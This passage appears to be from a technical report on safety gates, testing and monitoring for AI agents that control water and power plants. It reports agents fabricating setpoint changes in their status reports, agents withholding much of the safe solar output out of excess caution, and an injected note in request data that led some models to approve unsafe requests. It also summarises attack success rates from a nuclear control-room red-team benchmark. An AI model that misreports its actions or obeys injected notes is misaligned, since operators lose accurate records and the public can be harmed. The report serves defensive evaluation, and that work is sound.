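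A series of actions can do harm even if each one passes the check. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the office example of an agent that may safely read a document containing passwords and may safely send an email, but can leak the passwords by doing one after the other. In a plant, a large pump motor heats up each time it starts. An agent with permission to start and stop pumps could restart one every five minutes, and each start might produce acceptable flow and pressure while the motor slowly overheated. The gate could count starts per hour, but only if an engineer had thought of that limit. Rafy tested only single actions and left sequences to future work.

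Some bad commands break no physical limit. Grid operators often turn down solar plants when excess power pushes its price below zero. Someone with a stolen login could send the same command on a day when the power is needed, and a gate based on limits would allow it because no line would overload. Blakely (2026), in *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, compared each command with what operators had done at similar hours, prices, sunlight levels and voltages. In simulations, this check refused 91.7% of the commands in one insider attack, but only 3.9% when the attacker waited for the wrong price and made mostly small reductions. In a broader offline test of such reductions, it refused about half.

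The contractor's false statement about the chlorine sensor belongs in this group. On an ordinary day, a setpoint of 0.64 leaves enough chlorine at the farthest tap, so the gate would release it even though the operator wanted 0.8. A comparison with past decisions might flag the value, but it would also flag some good values. Blakely's check refused 1.28% of legitimate commands. At that rate, with four proposals a day, the waterworks would have about 19 false rejections a year.

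## When the agent and its checker rely on the same false data

Suppose the waterworks' new chlorine sensor reads 25% high, so SCADA shows 0.8 milligrams per litre when the treated water contains only 0.64. Before a quiet holiday weekend, the agent reads the historian and proposes keeping the setpoint at 0.8. The gate's twin starts from the same wrong reading and predicts that 0.28 will remain when the water reaches the farthest tap 36 hours later, which is above the minimum of 0.25. The gate therefore doesn't detect that only 0.23 will actually remain.

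In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where the gate approves an unsafe action because the measurements or records it shares with the agent are false. The cause may be an attacker, a faulty sensor or a clerical error, and the gate usually can't distinguish between them. TwinGridShield has this weakness, and so do other kinds of check. *GridAnchor* (2026) notes that predictive safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands just enough to keep them within limits, also rely on whatever state and forecasts they receive.

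### Why more reviewers may not help

The plant could ask a second language model to review each proposal. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures how much protection this adds by counting the separate faults needed to mislead enough reviewers. If three of five reviewers must approve an action, and three of the five read the same data feed, one fault in that feed is enough. Adding reviewers cannot raise the number of faults needed if three votes still suffice, and using models from different companies doesn't help if they read the same feed. Two data services also count as one if both query the same database.

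Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, measured the effect on simulated IT tasks such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. An action could go ahead only after two favourable reviews by small language models. In many of the tests, the agent had used out-of-date data. The table shows how often unsafe actions passed both reviews.

| Reviewers | Both use the agent's data source | One uses an independent source |
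|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by about 11. The independent source helped much less when it was also out of date. In those cases, two different models with different sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions.

The effect also disappeared in a separate test on financial tables. One reviewer rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers with the correct table than with the corrupted one. Both models had only about 4 billion parameters, so they may not have been able to interpret the tables well enough to benefit from correct data.

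A checker can share an agent's misunderstanding as well as its data. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a coding agent that misreads the requirements and then writes tests based on the same misreading, so its program passes. If a plant uses an agent to write PLC code, someone else should write the tests from the original requirements.

### Solar exports and the voltage limit

Xia studied shared evidence in local power grids, where an agent decides how much electricity solar plants may export. Exports raise the voltage on nearby lines. Kuiper (2024) explains in *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* that too much exported power can push local poles and wires past their technical limits, mainly on voltage and heat. Australian network companies once set fixed export limits very low because they could see little of what was happening on their lines.

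Some electricity networks now adjust solar export limits during the day. According to *Solar Flexible Exports*, SA Power Networks offers new solar customers a choice between a fixed limit of at most 1.5 kilowatts per phase and a flexible limit of up to 10, which the company updates over the internet. Endeavour Energy made flexible limits the default for eligible new systems on its network in November 2026, according to its *Flexible exports*.

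Engineers often express voltage per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value. On a 120-volt supply, 1.05 per unit is 126 volts. Xia counts a request as safe if it leaves the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit everywhere.

To check a request, the gate needs the present voltage along the whole feeder, the network of lines that leaves a substation. The utility measures voltage in only a few places, so software calculates the rest by state estimation. OpenEI's *OEDI SI/Use Cases/Distribution System State Estimation* explains that this method combines a mathematical model of the grid with noisy sensor readings to estimate the grid's true state. If there are more readings than unknowns, the software can filter out some of the errors. Bad-data tests then check for readings inconsistent with the rest.

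These tests work badly when few other readings can be used to check the false one. Xia's grid had little other data to check the solar plants' reports about themselves, so false reports could shift the estimated voltage without failing the tests. Real plants send such reports through their manufacturers' cloud services, and Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) warns that undetected false data may lead grid operators to take actions that endanger the system. A human approver who sees the same estimate is therefore exposed to the same error.

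### An independent reading and a small trial

Xia's remedy is to take a voltage reading from a source that the attacker does not control, add the rise that the twin predicts, and compare the total with the limit:

y + Δv ≤ V_max

Here y is the reading from a customer's smart meter, Δv is the predicted rise at that meter and V_max is 1.05. The readings reach the gate without passing through the solar plants' cloud services.

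Suppose false data produces an estimate of 1.035 at a house near the solar plants, and the twin predicts a rise of 0.012. The total is 1.047, so an ordinary gate approves the request. But the smart meter at the house reads 1.041. Adding 0.012 gives 1.053, so the independent gate rejects the request and passes it to an operator.

Simply comparing the meter with the estimate would work less well. In this example they differ by 0.006, only about twice the meter's typical error in Xia's study, so a test sensitive enough to flag that difference would also raise many false alarms. When the data was false, a gate that compared the two approved 58% of unsafe requests, while one that added the predicted rise to the reading approved 3.2%.

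The sum also limits how wrong an approval can be. At any meter the gate has checked, the final voltage can exceed 1.05 by at most the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise. If the meter reads 0.003 too low and the true rise is 0.001 larger than predicted, the voltage could reach 1.054. This limit doesn't apply at places the gate has not checked, so the choice of meters matters. The gate uses the four points where the twin predicts the largest rise. When Xia instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, which false data can lower, the unsafe-approval rate increased from 3.2% to 15%.

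A correct meter reading gives the right starting voltage, but the predicted rise depends on the utility's records. If those records may be wrong, the gate can release a quarter or half of the request as a trial and read the meters again. Suppose a meter reads 1.033 and the twin predicts a rise of 0.012, for a total of 1.045. Half the request should add 0.006, but the meter shows an increase of 0.010. The full request would then add about 0.020 and bring the voltage to 1.053, so the gate rejects it. A constant meter error doesn't affect the measured rise, because it is the same in both readings.

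### Results on a simulated feeder

Xia tested the gates with 1,654 requests on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar plants. The true state of the grid was in a separate model that only the evaluation software could access. This avoids the weakness of Rafy's main test, which used the same model to approve actions and evaluate the results. Xia also made the requests deliberately difficult, with every safe one leaving the highest voltage within 1% of the limit.

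The table compares the gates under stealthy false data, meaning false reports the attacker designed to pass the bad-data tests. The last column shows the false-rejection rate when all the data was true.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with true data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
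| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Fresh readings from the solar plants, plus predicted rise | 82% | 18% |
| Independent meters, plus predicted rise | 3.2% | 21% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Without the attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the same unsafe requests. A safety margin gave poor protection because an attacker who knew the margin could compensate for it. Asking the solar plants for new readings also gave little protection because the attacker could falsify those too.

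The gate's performance also depended on how it used the independent readings. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator, which weighed them against the false reports, they corrected a median of only 16% of the error at the metered points. With both gates set to reject a similar share of safe requests, the gate using this estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the gate that added the predicted rise directly to the readings. Giving the solar plants' reports much less weight in the estimator removed most of this difference, but someone has to know in advance which source to distrust.

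When only the plants making the request sent false reports, the version of the estimator that gave solar reports less weight approved fewer unsafe requests than the direct check.

Attacks succeeded more often when they were designed for the gate they targeted. In a new set of 300 cases, an attack designed for the ordinary gate got 11% of unsafe requests past the independent gate, while attacks designed for the independent gate got 20% past it. Attacks designed for the estimator that used the meter readings got 78% past it. Few of the independent gate's failures were large. It approved 1.7% of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, while the estimator approved 43%.

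The 20% figure applies to a corrected version of the gate. In an earlier version, the predicted rise still depended partly on data the attacker could alter, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia fixed this by basing the prediction on the export limits the operator had set. The independent gate must therefore track the origin of every number in its sum, including the twin's own inputs.

All these figures come from one feeder, with each request tested at a single moment. The requests near the limit were all in one part of the feeder, which had half the solar capacity. The false-data test included 147 unsafe requests, so the 3.1% represents only four or five requests. The attacker also could not alter the smart meters. The large gap between the ordinary and independent gates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentages could be quite different on another grid.

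### Fewer unsafe approvals, more false rejections

Rafy's study did not determine how many safe requests a stricter gate would block. In Xia's study, that number depends partly on how many meters the gate reads.

| Meters read | Unsafe requests approved under false data | Safe requests rejected with true data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Each meter added to the gate makes it more likely to catch a high voltage, but also more likely to reject a safe request because of a measurement error. In Xia's tests without the trial step, reducing the meters' constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered both unsafe approvals, from 4.0% to 1.4%, and false rejections, from 36% to 9%.

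Suppose a network company receives 100 safe requests a month that are as close to the limit as Xia's. When the data is true, the ordinary gate would reject three and the independent gate 22, so operators would have 19 more requests to review. The added protection matters only when the data is false, and nobody knows how often that will happen. If the operators also reject the 19, solar owners lose income. According to Australia's energy regulator, AER (2024), flexible limits benefit other customers too, because better use of existing lines postpones the cost of new ones.

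The company could reduce this drawback by using the independent check only for requests near the limit. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. It would almost never reject a safe request far from the limit. Checking fewer requests would also save time, since reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes.

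But false data can make a risky request look far from the limit. If the company uses the estimate to decide which requests need the independent check, an attacker may be able to avoid the check. A safer rule would use something the attacker can't change, such as the size of the request or the utility's own list of weak lines.

### When the meters share the wrong records

Local power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and most houses connect to only one. If the records list a solar plant under the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. The smart meters may not reveal the mistake, because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. So although the meters were independent of an attacker in the previous test, here they share a source of error with the twin.

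Such errors are common. In *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries*, Blakely and Reno compared 15 months of smart-meter voltages from a feeder in the northeastern United States with the utility's records. They concluded that about 9% of the feeder's 1,055 customers had the wrong phase label. On two other feeders in the area, their results differed from about twice that share of the labels, but they checked those results less thoroughly.

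In *IMoFi (Intelligent Model Fidelity)*, Reno, Blakely and colleagues (2022) trace errors in grid models to unrecorded maintenance, data-entry mistakes and gradual changes to the network. Sending staff to check every connection is expensive, so errors often go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

Xia tested six kinds of error in the records or settings, with no attacker involved. Two of them, a wrong switch position and a wrong capacitor status, were large enough for the bad-data tests to catch. In those two cases, the ordinary gate approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected most or all of the safe ones. The table shows how many unsafe requests each gate approved with the other four errors.

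| What the records got wrong | Ordinary gate | Independent meters | Meters and trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solar plant's phase | 42% | 28% | 12% |
| The impedance of a local line | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| Whether an inverter's voltage control was on | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| The setting of a voltage regulator | 14% | 1% | 1% |

The trial step helped most with phase errors, but the trial was often too small to give a clear result. Xia's gate makes a half-size trial only if the voltage would stay safe even with a rise 50% larger than predicted. Otherwise it makes a quarter-size trial, and the difference between the predicted and measured rise may be hard to distinguish from noise. A larger trial would make the difference easier to detect but could itself push the voltage over the limit.

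A utility can also correct its records before it relies on a gate. In *Applying Sensor-Based Phase Identification With AMI Voltage in Distribution Systems*, Blakely, Reno and colleagues describe a method that identifies phases using smart meters and other sensors along the feeder. They applied it to four utility feeders, and the utility's field checks confirmed the predictions.

### Three Claude models with access to the meters

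Xia also tested whether a language-model agent would look for independent evidence when no gate required it to. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each received tools for running the state estimator and the twin, reading smart meters, making a trial step and submitting a decision. They could approve a request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a person. In the basic test, their instructions did not set out the checking rules.

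The agents read the meters unprompted in 89% to 100% of runs, although Xia had expected them to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate. They detected that the readings near the solar plants were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. False data alone led to no violations by the agents in 174 unsafe requests, while a simple program that relied on the estimate approved all of them.

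A note in the request data claiming that no check was necessary weakened this habit. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar plants that had made the request and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. When Xia applied the independent gate to these decisions, it blocked all three approvals.

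The table counts unsafe requests that ended with the voltage above the limit when no gate was in place.

| Model | False data | False data and the note | Wrong phase records | Wrong phase records, checking rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

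Putting checking rules in the prompt did not reliably help when phase records were wrong. Haiku did better with the rules and the other two models did worse, but differences this small could easily be chance. The rules were also simpler than the gate's statistical tests, and a program that followed the rules exactly allowed six violations in the same 23 cases. With the enforced gate, the three models committed one violation in total.

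The zero in 174 is weaker evidence than it looks because the results are not fully independent. They come from 29 grid situations, each tested with two versions of the attack and three models. The attacks also did not adapt to the agents' behavior. All three models come from one company, and the tools, which Xia designed, made the meters easy to find. An agent whose tools provided only the estimate could not have made the comparison.

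The agents were also cautious when the data was true. Without a gate, they released 68% to 76% of the solar power in safe requests, while the simple program with the independent gate released 96%. Adding the gate lowered the agents' share by at most four percentage points, so most of the lost output came from their own caution.

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In half the runs they could choose whether to use it, and in the other half an approval took effect only if the gate had accepted it. When the gate was optional, Haiku used it 93% of the time and Sonnet always did. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. Both increases are small enough that they could be due to chance.

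Nearly all these violations happened because the gate had accepted an unsafe request, usually one with wrong phase records, so requiring the agents to use the gate more often could not fix the problem. After quarter-size trials, 44 of the 135 requests the gate accepted were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after half-size trials. But the smaller trials also tended to involve riskier requests, because the gate used them when the voltage was already close to the limit.

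A compulsory check still matters for an agent that would otherwise skip it. Xia also ran a program that never called the gate. It caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although it then released no extra solar power. A plant can't know whether a new model version or an injected note will make its agent more likely to skip the check, so it has good reason to enforce the check even if the current agent is careful.

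### Finding independent evidence at the waterworks

The waterworks can start by tracing each number that its agent and gate use back to the instrument or person that produced it. The chlorine value appears on the SCADA screen, in the historian and in the office copy, but all three come from one sensor. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes that two pieces of evidence should not count as independent if the same uncontrolled fault could make both wrong. It also recommends checking where the data actually came from, since two tools that should be separate may use the same stored copy.

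A hand-tested water sample is the simplest independent evidence in the holiday-weekend example. It would show 0.64 instead of 0.8, and the gate could then calculate that only 0.23 would reach the farthest tap. A second sensor would give a reading sooner, but if the same contractor calibrated both sensors with the same faulty reference solution, both could be wrong by the same amount. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns similarly that related sensors in computer networks may agree and still be wrong.

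The utility should decide in advance where operators take the sample. If the agent chose, it might make the same mistake as Sonnet and check many readings in the wrong place. The result also has to reach the gate without passing through the agent, so the operator should enter it directly.

The operator could also try a smaller step first, though this is slow. If the agent proposes raising the setpoint from 0.8 to 1.0, the operator could raise it to 0.9 and test the treated water by hand. The hand tests would show an increase of 0.1 if the sensor is accurate, but only 0.08 if it reads 25% high. A simple test kit may not detect that 0.02 difference. The sample taken before the trial would be more useful, because its result would differ from the sensor reading by 0.16 if the sensor reads 25% high.

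## Testing the system before and during use

A hand-tested water sample protects the town only if an operator takes it on time and enters the right number, and the gate uses that number. The waterworks has to test the model, the gate and the operators together to confirm this, because examining each one separately isn't enough. Testing has to start where a mistake cannot reach the water supply.

### From a simulator to the real pump

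CISA advises plants to test an AI system first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and to put it into production only after enough testing. The first tests can use a simple simulator, which lets engineers try many versions quickly. The waterworks could divide the production stage into a read-only trial and a period of limited authority. The stopping conditions below are examples for this plant and do not come from a standard.

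| Stage | What to measure | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Chlorine at the farthest tap, attack success rate, and the gate's unsafe-approval and false-rejection rates | An unsafe setpoint gets past the gate, or the agent does no better than the PLC alone |
| Hardware outside production | Response of a spare PLC to wrong, late and missing commands | A command bypasses the gate, or the PLC stops dosing when the agent is silent |
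| Read-only trial | Proposals compared with hand tests and operators' decisions; data leaving the site | An unsafe proposal that nobody can explain, or data sent to an unlisted address |
| Limited authority | Results of accepted proposals, operators' performance in exercises, and the agent's reports compared with the PLC's log | A change outside the agent's permissions, or operators who miss planted errors in an exercise |

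After a failure, engineers fix the fault and resume testing from the earliest stage that the fix could affect. If they give the agent new instructions, for example, they test it in the simulator again.

The simulator should measure what happens to the water, because an agent can describe a setpoint as cautious and still leave too little chlorine at the farthest tap. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) applies this principle to 41 kinds of task in power engineering. It uses an ordinary program to recalculate the physics behind each answer and does not score the agent's explanation.

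The utility should also record each decision the gate makes. In *OperAItor*, a smaller language model ran a simulated chemical plant through 20 scenarios. The plant stopped in 13 of them when nothing checked the model's actions, in 15 when another language model judged them, and in 12 when a digital twin did. Differences of one or two scenarios could be chance. The counts also don't measure how often each check approved a bad action or rejected a good one, so an engineer could not tell from them what to repair.

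The software can require a successful simulation before a change reaches hardware. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a filter that does this for machines that process material in long continuous rolls. The filter checks operating limits and rejects changes that are abrupt enough to damage a motor or that stay within the limits but make control worse. It also prepares to restore the old settings in case the real machine behaves differently from the simulation.

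In the second stage, called hardware in the loop, a spare PLC runs the real control program while a computer simulates the sensor, pump and tank. At the waterworks, engineers could send the PLC a setpoint outside the permitted range, deliver an approved setpoint three hours late, and then disconnect the agent. The PLC should refuse both setpoints and continue dosing without the agent. CISA also recommends testing for delays and checking that any new remote connection follows the plant's existing rules. A virtual PLC can speed up tests that don't depend on physical effects.

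The read-only trial, often called shadow mode, uses live data. Software stores the agent's proposals without showing them to the operators, who might otherwise follow them and spoil the comparison. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes such a trial for factories and notes that real operation can reveal things the simulator left out, such as temporary maintenance or a shift change.

If the agent proposes 0.64 milligrams of chlorine per litre before a holiday weekend and the operator keeps 0.8, the agent may have ignored a limit it was given, or the simulator may have assumed that water always reaches the farthest tap in 24 hours. If the simulator's assumption is the cause, engineers should correct it and rerun the earlier tests. Sometimes the evidence will be too poor to identify the cause. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* warns that if every mismatch is counted as the agent's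 error, errors in the test itself are never found.

Monitoring software needs a silent trial as well. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that watches a non-industrial agent for signs of made-up content. On its first day, it raised a false alarm over star ratings that were repetitive for a good reason, and the alarm would have recurred daily. The developers fixed the rule, and the program then raised no alarms for 26 days. This suggests that false alarms are uncommon, but the waterworks would also have to test its monitor on known faults to learn whether it detects them.

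In the last stage, operators begin to see the agent's proposals and may enter them. Letting software send values directly would be a further step, with its own trial and a narrower range. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports a rare example of such direct control on real equipment. Agents adjusted setpoints through a safety layer to keep the temperature or humidity in a target band, and no person changed a setpoint during the runs. The agents reached the band in 12 of 14 runs. In one run, the agent raised a humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the reading approached the top of the band.

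The software refused two commands for a setpoint that the plant does not open to outside changes. Another run stopped early after five refusals in a row, because the agent kept requesting changes after reaching its total limit. After every run, the researchers' system read back the settings and confirmed that the original values were in place. The waterworks could copy all of these precautions. Fourteen runs are too few to estimate how often rare failures would occur.

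### Five language-model operators in a nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench*, from June 2026, is the most detailed public test of language models as plant operators under attack. In each run, agents using the same model fill five jobs in a simulated nuclear control room. A senior operator has final command, two others run the reactor and turbine sides, a fourth does minor field work, and a safety adviser reviews decisions independently.

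An ordinary program calculates the state of the plant from 14 variables, including pressures and temperatures. It also tracks whether each of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core and keeping the containment building sealed, is intact, degraded or lost. An attack counts as successful only if a function is lost, so scoring doesn't require another language model to evaluate what the operators wrote.

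The attacker can send messages to the team but cannot operate equipment. A session lasts up to ten turns, and after each one the attacker receives a short summary of what happened. High-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor.

For the main comparison, the researchers replayed the messages from 149 recorded sessions, in the same order, against four models.

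| Model | Successful attacks in 149 sessions | Attack success rate | Sessions in which only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The counts imply that 37 sessions defeated exactly one model, 11 defeated two and 2 defeated three. *NRT-Bench* describes the failures as nearly disjoint. It suggests that a panel of all four models, each able to veto an action, would have blocked all 50 attacks, though it calls this an upper bound.

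If the four models had failed independently at these rates, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model, and the expected number defeating all four would have been 0.02. The actual counts, 50 and 0, are close to that, so the lack of overlap does not show that the models were especially likely to resist attacks that defeated the others. A panel of models that fail independently would still be useful, but an attacker who knew about it could look for messages that work on every member. All four models would also be exposed to the same false sensor reading.

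#### Guardrails and a second set of attacks

In a separate test, the researchers ran 574 sessions on each of two models, with new attack messages for each model. They varied whether the plant was running normally or had a small coolant leak, whether the safety adviser was present, and whether ten extra guardrail layers were on. One of these layers requires two team members to agree on a high-impact action.

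The guardrails lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. With about 287 sessions per condition, the rise could easily be chance, and the drop is of borderline statistical significance. There is little evidence that the guardrails harmed Claude, and none that they helped it.

The difference was much larger when the plant was running normally with every guardrail on and the adviser present. In that combination, attacks succeeded in 1 of 72 sessions on GPT-5.4 mini and 31 of 72 on Claude. According to the logs, the adviser running on Claude approved many requests that the adviser running on GPT-5.4 mini vetoed. If the waterworks adds a second language model as a reviewer, it therefore has to test the exact model it will use. *NRT-Bench* cautions that its largest gaps need confirmation from repeated runs.

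The ranking of the models also changed with the attacks. Claude had the lowest rate in the replay, at 8.7%, but in the second test its rate was 37.5% and GPT-5.4 mini's was 23.7%. The replay used a filtered selection of sessions, so the figures from the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, a utility that saw only the replay results might have chosen the model that did worse against new attacks.

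The simulator is abstract and text-based, and cannot reproduce the physics of a real reactor. In the replay, the attacks could not adapt to each model, and the researchers had created some of them against one model. They ran each model with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and used two of the four available plant scenarios. The models were small, and newer versions of some were available by late 2026. None of the percentages is an estimate for a working nuclear plant, much less for a waterworks.

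The waterworks could still use the same definition of harm. An attack in its simulator would count as successful if the chlorine at the farthest tap fell below 0.25 milligrams per litre or the treated water exceeded the upper limit, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

### The Energy Department's testbeds

A small utility may not have the staff to build such tests. In April, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, a platform that tests energy companies' models by attacking them. CESER is the department's cybersecurity office. The results indicate how vulnerable a model is to attacks and leaks, and how well it performs when something else fails.

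The department announced Stormbreaker in July in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). The testbed extends Mjölnir to language models and agents in power systems and OT. Comparing models on a fixed set of questions may not predict how an agent will behave in a plant, because the agent's behavior also depends on its instructions and tools. Stormbreaker offers two other kinds of test.

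In configuration transfer, the user changes one or more parts of the system and measures the effect. At the waterworks, engineers could give the agent the same tampered work order twice, once with access to the setpoint tool and once without. In limit discovery, the user makes a task harder until the model fails. Engineers might make a simulated sensor read 5% high, then 10%, then 15%, and note when the agent stops flagging the reading.

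The department's announcements include no results from either testbed, and none appear to be public elsewhere as of early December 2026. Xia, writing in November, mentions only Stormbreaker's release. If a supplier tells the waterworks that it used one of the testbeds, the waterworks should ask which configuration the supplier tested, what counted as a failure and how many attempts it made.

Organisations get access to Stormbreaker through a wider programme, which the department describes in *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. The programme develops defences against AI-enabled attacks, uses AI for defence, and protects the AI that energy companies use. Utilities, suppliers and other organisations can ask for a demonstration, so a waterworks could apply, although the work focuses on energy.

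### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent has the same unknown chance p of proposing an unsafe setpoint in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no unsafe setpoint is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of 299 trials without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. A utility that sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the utility needs 473 trials in total to support the same statement.

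Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation. The table also shows how long a read-only trial would take if the agent made four proposals a day.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time at four proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 15 days |
| 1% or more | 299 | 75 days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About two years |

Even a low failure rate matters over a long period. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 exposures is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At four proposals a day, the waterworks would reach 1,000 in about eight months. The gate and the operator might stop an unsafe proposal, so the utility also needs to measure how often they fail to do so.

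By the same formula, the 26 days without a false alarm in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* are still compatible with false alarms on as many as one day in nine.

A simulator can produce thousands of trials cheaply. 299 decisions would cost about $22 at the price Xia measured for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the effort goes into writing 299 cases that differ in ways that matter. Running one tampered work order 299 times is closer to one trial than to 299, because the model will often respond similarly. Checks five minutes apart on the live plant are not independent either, since they share the same weather, sensor and notes. A 75-day trial in spring would also miss the August heat, when chlorine disappears faster.

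#### Why attackers break the calculation

An attacker can search for an input that works, so random testing can understate the risk. If one of 1,000 possible wordings of an injected instruction always works and the rest never do, a test of 299 wordings chosen at random would miss it 70% of the time. The utility would then report a failure rate below 1%, which would be true of randomly chosen wordings. But an attacker who tried a different wording each time would eventually find the one that works and could then keep using it.

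Real attackers can improve on the test attacks by learning from each refusal. When no detectors were in place, the automated attacker in Anthropic's tests failed in most of its attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 but succeeded at least once in most scenarios. A failure probability estimated from ordinary trials with no failures therefore applies to accidental errors and attacks like those in the test, but not to determined attackers.

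To test against deliberate attacks, the waterworks could instead hire people who know how the agent and gate work and give them a fixed amount of time to attack the system in the simulator. It should count how many different scenarios they succeed in, and treat any route to an unsafe setpoint as a fault to repair, however many attempts it took. If they find nothing, the waterworks has learned only that these people failed in that time, so it still needs the permission limits and the hard-wired cut-off.

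The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that current test methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They recommend testing an agent at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. At the waterworks, a good result for an agent that only answers questions would not justify giving it the setpoint tool.

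### What to record during operation

Once the agent is in use, the plant should keep enough evidence of every decision for an investigator to reconstruct it. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, and tracking what data leaves the plant and from which device and account. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the logs should show tool calls and their results in a form people can read, and that agents should have no write access to the logs.

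At the waterworks, one record would contain the model version, the full context, each tool call with its result, the gate's decision, the operator's decision and the setpoint that the PLC then used. Full contexts take up a lot of space because they repeat the same plant description, so the software could store that description once and link to it from each record.

The agent's own account of its actions cannot replace these records. In one of the live runs in *Narrow and Deep*, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, and it claimed to have read back the values for four of them. It twice noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on those reports might have looked for a broken valve.

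When the agent used GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in a run lacked support in the current turn's evidence, often because the agent described the plant without calling a tool. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant in every turn, the range was 4% to 19%. A program that compares each reported change with the PLC's log would catch the invented setpoint changes without interpreting the rest of the text.

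Most signs of manipulation or leakage also have innocent explanations, so each needs a first check that someone on the night shift can carry out.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a setpoint when the operator asked only for an explanation | The model misread the question | The documents it read just before |
| Proposals move steadily towards the lower limit | The water is getting colder and chlorine lasts longer | A hand-tested sample |
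| The agent reports a change that the PLC's log lacks | The model made it up | Both logs and the present setpoint |
| Tool calls fail or the gate refuses them repeatedly | A software update changed a tool | The arguments of the refused calls |
| A query is unusually long or goes to a new address | Someone added a feature | The saved text of the query |

A limit on query length could reveal some leaks. If the waterworks normally sends redacted summaries of 2,500 tokens and the agent adds a PLC program of 20,000 tokens, the query will be nine times its usual size. A leaked password would hardly change the length, so CISA also recommends software that inspects prompts and outputs for sensitive data. The utility could set this software to search for valve names and parts of its PLC code.

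The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The live trial ended the run after five refusals in a row. At the same threshold, the waterworks could remove the setpoint tool but still let the agent answer questions. A person would then have to restore the tool. Someone could deliberately trigger this rule to disable the tool, but the PLC would keep dosing at the last approved setpoint.

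### Testing again after a change

A passed test applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools, gate and plant that was tested. In *NRT-Bench*, two models with identical guardrails had very different results, so approving the guardrails alone would have meant little. The waterworks should repeat its simulator tests whenever it changes the model, even if the provider describes the update as minor, and whenever it changes the instructions, adds a tool or updates the twin.

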